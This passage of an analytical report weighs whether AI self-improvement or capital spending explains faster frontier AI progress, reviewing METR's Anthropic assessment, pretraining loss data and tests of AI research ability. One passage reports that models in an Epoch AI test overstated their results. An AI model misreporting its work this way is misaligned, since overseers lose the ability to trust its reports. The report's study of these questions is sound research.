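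*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes a similar split for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It treats each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, as the sum of contributions from training compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and anything peculiar to that model. It measures scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers after a correction for guessing.

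The best model early in the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, while the model-specific part subtracted 1.3. Compute alone added more than the total gain, as the spending route would predict.

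However, these data end before AI agents did much research and leave out models that reason at length before answering. The compute figures for the largest proprietary models are outside estimates. The analysis also assumes each developer's advantage is fixed, so it could not detect a developer whose software was improving faster and faster.

Comparing one model from each developer would show very little. Mertens and colleagues find that even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. That difference is more than five doublings, which is larger than the gap in the example above. If the scatter is roughly normal, an analyst would need about 70 models from each developer to reliably detect a software advantage of one doubling. Flagship models may vary less, but developers release only a few a year.

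### Predictions for each route

In the table, "mixture" means that automated research does speed progress up, but only with compute that income or investors pay for.

| | Self-improvement | Capital | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress left over after removing compute growth | Speeds up, most of all at the leader | Stays steady and is similar across developers | Speeds up while research compute is growing and slows when it stops |
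| When speed-ups happen | Within months of a developer starting to use a better model internally | After new data centers open or larger training runs finish | After both a better model and more chips arrive |
| Whether compute ranks predict capability ranks | Poorly, and less well over time | Well | Well, but capability gaps are larger than compute alone would produce |
| Research compute compared with compute for sales | Research takes a growing share, especially for running automated researchers | Sales keep a large share because they pay for expansion | Both grow, and sales pay for research |
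| Reinvested income | The lead can widen without it | The leader's income grows faster than its rivals', followed by its compute | Better software raises income, which buys compute for more research |
| Followers' lag in months | Holds steady or grows even as progress speeds up | Holds steady if the compute ratio does, and grows slowly if the ratio rises | Grows when the leader adds compute and its research speeds up |

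Leftover progress is the most direct test of self-improvement, but extra compute also allows more experiments, which lead to better software. Leftover progress therefore supports self-improvement only if it speeds up by more than the extra experiments would explain. The clearest evidence would be a developer's software progress speeding up while its stock of chips stays almost the same.

Ranks are a weaker test because so few developers compete at the frontier. Five developers can be ranked in 120 orders, so even if compute had no effect, the compute and capability rankings would match exactly or differ by one swap of neighbors about 4% of the time. A near-perfect match would therefore provide modest evidence for the outspending route, and a looser match would provide very little. Repeated comparisons would help only if the rankings changed between them.

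The compute a company uses to run its own models as researchers is better evidence of automated research than its overall split of compute between research and sales, especially if that use grows faster than the compute serving customers. A young company funded by investors may put most of its compute into research without having automated any of it.

In the RAND simulations in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, leaders with self-improvement reach a 100-fold income gap after about 10 years on average, and leaders that rely on accumulation tend to reach it later. Starting from equal incomes and growing at a constant rate, the gap would have to double about every 18 months to reach 100-fold in 10 years.

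This difference would be hard to use early on because, in RAND's illustrative cases, all the paths look the same until the leader's six-month head start ends. A fast start is therefore not evidence of self-improvement. The averages also leave out leaders that need more than 20 years, and they describe whole economies, not companies.

### Why attribution can fail

Splitting a gap into compute and software does not show what caused either part. Suppose two developers start level, and one uses automated researchers to double its software efficiency. Its better model attracts customers, its income quadruples, and it buys four times as much compute. The split shows two doublings of compute and one of software, although the software gain brought in the money for the compute. The reverse can also happen, when new chips allow the experiments that produce better software. Dated records of internal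 model use, revenue and chip deliveries would at least show whether the software gain or the extra compute came first.

When an algorithm's efficiency advantage grows with scale, progress that comes from buying more compute can also look like progress from research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the transformer with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Suppose a follower trains at the smaller scale and a leader at the larger one, both using transformers. Measured against the older design, the leader's software would look about four times as efficient as the follower's, but the difference would come entirely from the leader's larger compute budget.

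A jump from a single large model can look like a lasting acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index jumped with its Mythos model, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the size of the speed-up depends on where the new trend begins. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it begins one model later, with Opus 4.6. Later models would help explain the jump. Progress should fall back toward its old pace if Mythos was mainly a larger model, and should stay fast or speed up further if automated research was responsible.

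The growth rate of an industry total can rise even when no company's growth rate does. Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third.

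Most benchmark tasks are well specified and have answers that are easy to check, and AI systems learn such tasks fastest. Epoch AI dates a marked acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. A new training method invented by people can thus produce the same kind of acceleration as self-improvement. In a related analysis, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A developer could also pull ahead on benchmarks without getting any better at choosing research directions.

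Developers often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so public rankings partly reflect who releases models quickly. If a leader starts holding models back, followers will seem to catch up even as the true gap widens. Public tests also can't measure how much a model speeds up its developer's research, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, so some of the evidence has to come from inside companies.

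Staff surveys can also be unreliable evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of employees' use of the company's model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

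Even an accurate measure of staff productivity would leave the speed of progress uncertain. Thomas Kwa of METR considers a case in which work other than coding is a strict bottleneck and takes half of researchers' time. Even instant, perfect code would then at most double the number of projects they finish. If they produced eight times as much code, much of it would be code they would not previously have thought worth writing.

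Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that progress would double once research labor was about five times as fast. A fourfold productivity gain could therefore mean that progress has nearly doubled in speed or barely changed.

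### What companies could report

Much of the missing evidence is in companies' records. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring standardized reports on research spending, divided among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems as researchers. These figures would improve estimates of the returns to research effort. The reports could also cover AI systems' share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms become more efficient.

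*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures, several of which also cover safety and oversight. The table lists the data that would best distinguish the two routes, including financial data for the spending route.

| Data | What it would help to show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed each year to reach a fixed score | How fast software is improving | Gains may depend on larger training runs, and the highest achievable score may not have risen |
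| Compute for training, experiments, automated researchers and customers | Whether growth comes from automated research, larger models or sales | Companies may sort the same work differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing people | The share also rises with chip prices and larger training runs |
| Number of researchers | Whether developers still need them | It may rise until automation is complete, because AI makes each researcher more valuable |
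| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks AI systems have taken over | Priorities may change for other reasons |
| Quarterly income and compute purchases | Whether sales pay for a growing compute advantage | Investors can pay for compute before any income arrives |

These measures work best together. Suppose a developer spends $9 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else, making compute 90% of the total. Spending another $9 billion on compute raises that share to about 95%, whether the money goes to a larger training run or to running automated researchers. Only a breakdown of compute use can distinguish the two.

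*Decisive Economic Advantage* recommends tracking how fast deployment grows, how heavily the leader reinvests in hardware, and how much deployment improves its models. The last of these is the hardest to observe, but a developer could measure it by comparing two versions of a model, one trained with user data and one without.

Companies already publish some relevant figures voluntarily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how many workdays of effort the company's agents put in for each day of human work, how many experiments researchers run, how often agents succeed and how often people have to step in. OpenAI warns that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret. It also notes that its available compute grew while the number of experiments rose, so the rise does not by itself show that agents made research faster. OpenAI thinks companies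 should have to report such progress publicly.

The most useful figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals could learn a good deal about a developer's resources and plans from a breakdown of its compute, and many developers stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests confidential reports to governments, which could publish totals for the industry. Those totals could show that research was speeding up but not which company was pulling ahead, so officials or auditors would still need each company's figures. They would also need a way to verify those figures, since a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated.

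Even with good reporting, observers could miss the start of an explosion in AI progress. If one human task still held research up, progress could be slow even though measures of automation were high. Automating that task could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing those measures.

The two routes also predict different results if a developer lost the use of its best model for research but kept all its chips. Its software progress should slow sharply under self-improvement and much less under the capital route. Total compute figures alone would not be enough to identify such an interruption. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI tightened security rules on where staff could run its Astra model. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity,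 so the total barely changed.

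## What measurements of AI research speed show

From August to October 2026, Anthropic let the evaluator METR examine many of the internal records that could help distinguish the two routes. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping with the research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published training data that also suggest faster progress. But most of METR's best evidence is secret, the published data have other plausible explanations, and direct tests of AI systems' research ability give mixed results.

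### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

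Anthropic gave METR its unreleased models' benchmark scores and the date each model became available to most employees, so METR could put them on the same timeline as public models. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

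| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone do not establish that progress doubled. METR also based its overall judgment on evidence it could not publish, and the team was not unanimous.

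The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Nobody knows how far the same gains carry over into open-ended work.

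### Why METR credits AI

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so more compute can explain the acceleration only if compute began to grow faster. METR saw the company's internal compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The compute figures are not public, but a rough calculation shows how large an increase would explain the faster trend. A LessWrong user who redrew METR's graph puts the new trend at about 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), which implies an old trend of about 15. If each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points, the extra 14 points would take about three more doublings every year. A company whose training runs used to grow fourfold a year would have needed to grow them more than thirtyfold a year.

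Several possible causes remain after ruling out compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure.

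Outsiders can't see how METR got from the evidence to 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

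According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose where a redaction mattered, and it lists important evidence that it could and could not discuss. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the material METR saw included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. That analysis bears directly on whether automated research needs more compute.

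Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Scores on Anthropic's index jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Later models help show whether the jump came from a larger model or from faster research.

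A larger model could explain the jump. Judging by its price, Mythos was about five times as large as earlier models. If it also took five times as much compute to train, then at 4.5 points per doubling, the extra compute would add about 10 points, or eight months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. The jump was about that large. By one estimate, Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two months. Mythos also could not have helped with the research that produced it, although earlier Claude models could have.

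The results after Mythos are harder to explain by model size alone. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic's newer unreleased models count against that argument because their scores stay close to the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

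dprkay finds that the data also fit a mixed explanation quite well. In this version, Mythos brings a substantial jump, and scores then rise 1.63 times as fast as they did before it. Part of METR's 1.9 would then come from one unusually large model. The graph also contains less independent evidence than the number of points suggests. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay thinks they may be versions of the same underlying models.

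It seems most likely that Anthropic trained a larger model and that its research also sped up. The graph cannot show whether the lasting part came from AI assistance, hiring or better training methods that people devised.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, whereas benchmarks measure finished models. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over many tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. Its perplexity is 8, the same as for a random choice among eight equally likely tokens. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

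On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that most AI techniques draw on the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text, so developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Publishing the data had a drawback for OpenAI because it gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

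In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of roughly four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

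The steeper decline is surprising because, under standard scaling laws, the decline should have slowed if compute had grown steadily and nothing else had changed.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a LessWrong user, offers an explanation that does not require AI to have sped up research. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then said that a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, brought together two years of research. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which left time for one large training run of three to four months, or more than one if they overlapped. OpenAI could have solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used the extra compute it had accumulated over that time. gw does not claim to be certain that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

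The record fits this explanation well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If discoveries accumulated during that time and OpenAI then used them all at once, loss would stay nearly flat and then drop sharply. Averaged over the time since GPT-3.5, loss has fallen by very roughly 0.045 a year, which is about twice the old pace and less than a third of the new one.

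A backlog of old research eventually runs out, so gw's explanation would become much less convincing if loss kept falling by 0.156 a year through 2027 and 2028. Pachocki expects progress to speed up and thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

The test sample is also small, and Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and the published figures may not correct for this. The change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the old trend look flatter than it was.

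### Two companies with different breaks

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to METR's reading of the curve, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies tested their models on different data, so the sizes of the two declines are not directly comparable.

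Anthropic's curve is modest evidence for gw's explanation, since Anthropic had not let pretraining stall and its break is weaker than OpenAI's. But delayed training runs at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster.

Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. At 4.5 points per doubling of compute, that 22-point gain is equivalent to about a 30-fold increase in compute.

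This may help explain why loss fell much faster from February 2026 in OpenAI's data, while neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break at that time. In a research note of December 5, METR staff hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as extended reasoning, and that improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes.

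Benchmark scores have started rising faster before without AI-led research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The rate for Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why METR's result couldn't simply reflect Anthropic making the same change in training methods a year later.

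| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Rose about twice as fast from 2024, with no clear break in early 2026 | Rose about twice as fast from late 2025 |
| Pretraining loss | Fell about seven times as fast from February 2026 | Fell faster in 2026, but less clearly |
| Explanation without AI-led research | Delayed training runs and stored-up human research | Large-scale reasoning training, later than at OpenAI |

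nostalgebraist's argument is a strong one for the benchmark data. It also fits one exception to the 2024 acceleration, since Epoch AI found no speed-up on a test that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers may not have aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions.

But reasoning training does not easily explain why Anthropic's loss fell faster, because pretraining comes before reasoning training. A skeptic therefore needs a separate explanation for each company and another for Anthropic's loss. AI assistance could explain all of these changes, but then it is odd that OpenAI's capability scores did not also rise faster in 2026. Both companies were also buying far more compute. The public data do not show which explanation is right, though METR's redacted evidence might.

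What METR's result means for a lead also depends on how fast rivals are improving. A rival still improving at Anthropic's old pace would have fallen almost a year further behind between October 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI had already sped up by then, so Anthropic gained less on it. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI and is now improving faster.

### Eight times as much code

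Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. It warned that the number of lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa asked how much more research such an increase implies. In the simplest version of Kwa's model,

research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5,

which assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times.

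The answer hardly changes with how easily code and other work substitute for each other. The table shows what an eightfold increase in code implies for different elasticities of substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
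| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

With a low elasticity, other work becomes the bottleneck and researchers spend less time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. With a high elasticity, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. Kwa considers an elasticity of 0.3 implausible because it implies that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code, and they surely spend more. A strict bottleneck is impossible in this model because code output could then at most double, well short of the eightfold increase.

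Several things could make the true figure lower. AI may speed up routine code more than important code, and adjusting for this reduces the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. METR's earlier trial with open-source developers gave a central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines with AI, and correcting for this too leaves an increase of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also write code they hardly need, such as elaborate visualizations of a project's tasks, because it has become easy and fun. Kwa's central guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

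More productive researchers speed up AI progress by less than their own gain. Cotra works out how much faster they would have to work to double overall progress:

1. Progress comes from compute as well as software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. For example, if each used to contribute half of all progress, software has to improve three times as fast.
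2. Software research needs compute for experiments as well as labor. If the two matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labor. Allowing for some uncertainty about the size of the acceleration, a two- to threefold speed-up in software requires a four- to ninefold speed-up in labor.
3. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need even more help to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

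Applying the first two steps in reverse to Kwa's figure of 2.8 gives software progress about 1.7 times as fast and overall progress about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. The code data therefore support a noticeable acceleration but not a doubling. However, Kwa's figures are from the second quarter, and code per person was rising quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. Kwa also assumed that AI helped only with code.

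Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this fits the tenfold estimate surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its earlier trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them by about 20%. In the spring, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping Anthropic's staff as much as working four times as fast would.

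Most of the increase in code came after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos internally in early 2026, several months after the benchmark trend changed. This timing is consistent with METR's view that AI mattered less than other factors at first and more later.

### Tests of research ability

Faster coding helps people test their ideas. To take over research, AI systems would also have to choose experiments, interpret the results and come up with their own ideas.

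AI models already seem to choose experiments well. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 recruited experts. At that ratio, a developer using the model with 100,000 chips for experiments could learn as much as one relying on the experts with 230,000. Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so choosing experiments better could become an important way around a compute bottleneck.

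Inventing a new method is harder for AI models. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method was not new to them.

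In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. The agents did all the engineering for two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results.

METR's own tests gave similar results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that require judgment to METR's usual set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On METR's usual tasks, by contrast, the length of the tasks that models could complete had been doubling every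 four months. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

These tests are small. Epoch AI used one method, Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, and *TasteVal* used eight tasks. The tests also cover publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff have stronger ones.

The results are compatible with METR's assessment if people still supply most of the important ideas and AI helps them test many more ideas. Brinsa describes METR's findings similarly, although staff also reported early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. If people do still supply most of the important ideas, Anthropic would be short of the full automation that models of a software intelligence explosion assume.

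### Incentives and forecasts

Anthropic and OpenAI both need investors to believe that their models will keep improving quickly. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures on code were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. METR's assessment appeared shortly before the share sale. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such assessments. But METR depends on companies for access, and Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

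Anthropic's statements do not look like simple exaggeration. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

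A company can also have reasons to understate its acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

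The assessment surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

On November 10, the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the forecasters in the update now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave this only even odds of happening before 2029. The forecasters also now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

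The main evidence for the forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether that acceleration is real, whether AI caused it and whether it will grow. METR's public data provide some evidence that the acceleration is real, but little that AI caused it or that it will grow. Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

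Anthropic's scores since October 2025 fit a steeper straight line about as well as one could expect from so few models, which would mean that progress became faster but is no longer accelerating. AI research could still be speeding itself up. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra argues, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at double its old level. A gentle upward curve is also hard to distinguish from a straight line over a single year. If AI research is speeding itself up, Anthropic's index should rise by clearly more than 29 points over the year to October 2027, provided the company's compute does not also start growing faster.
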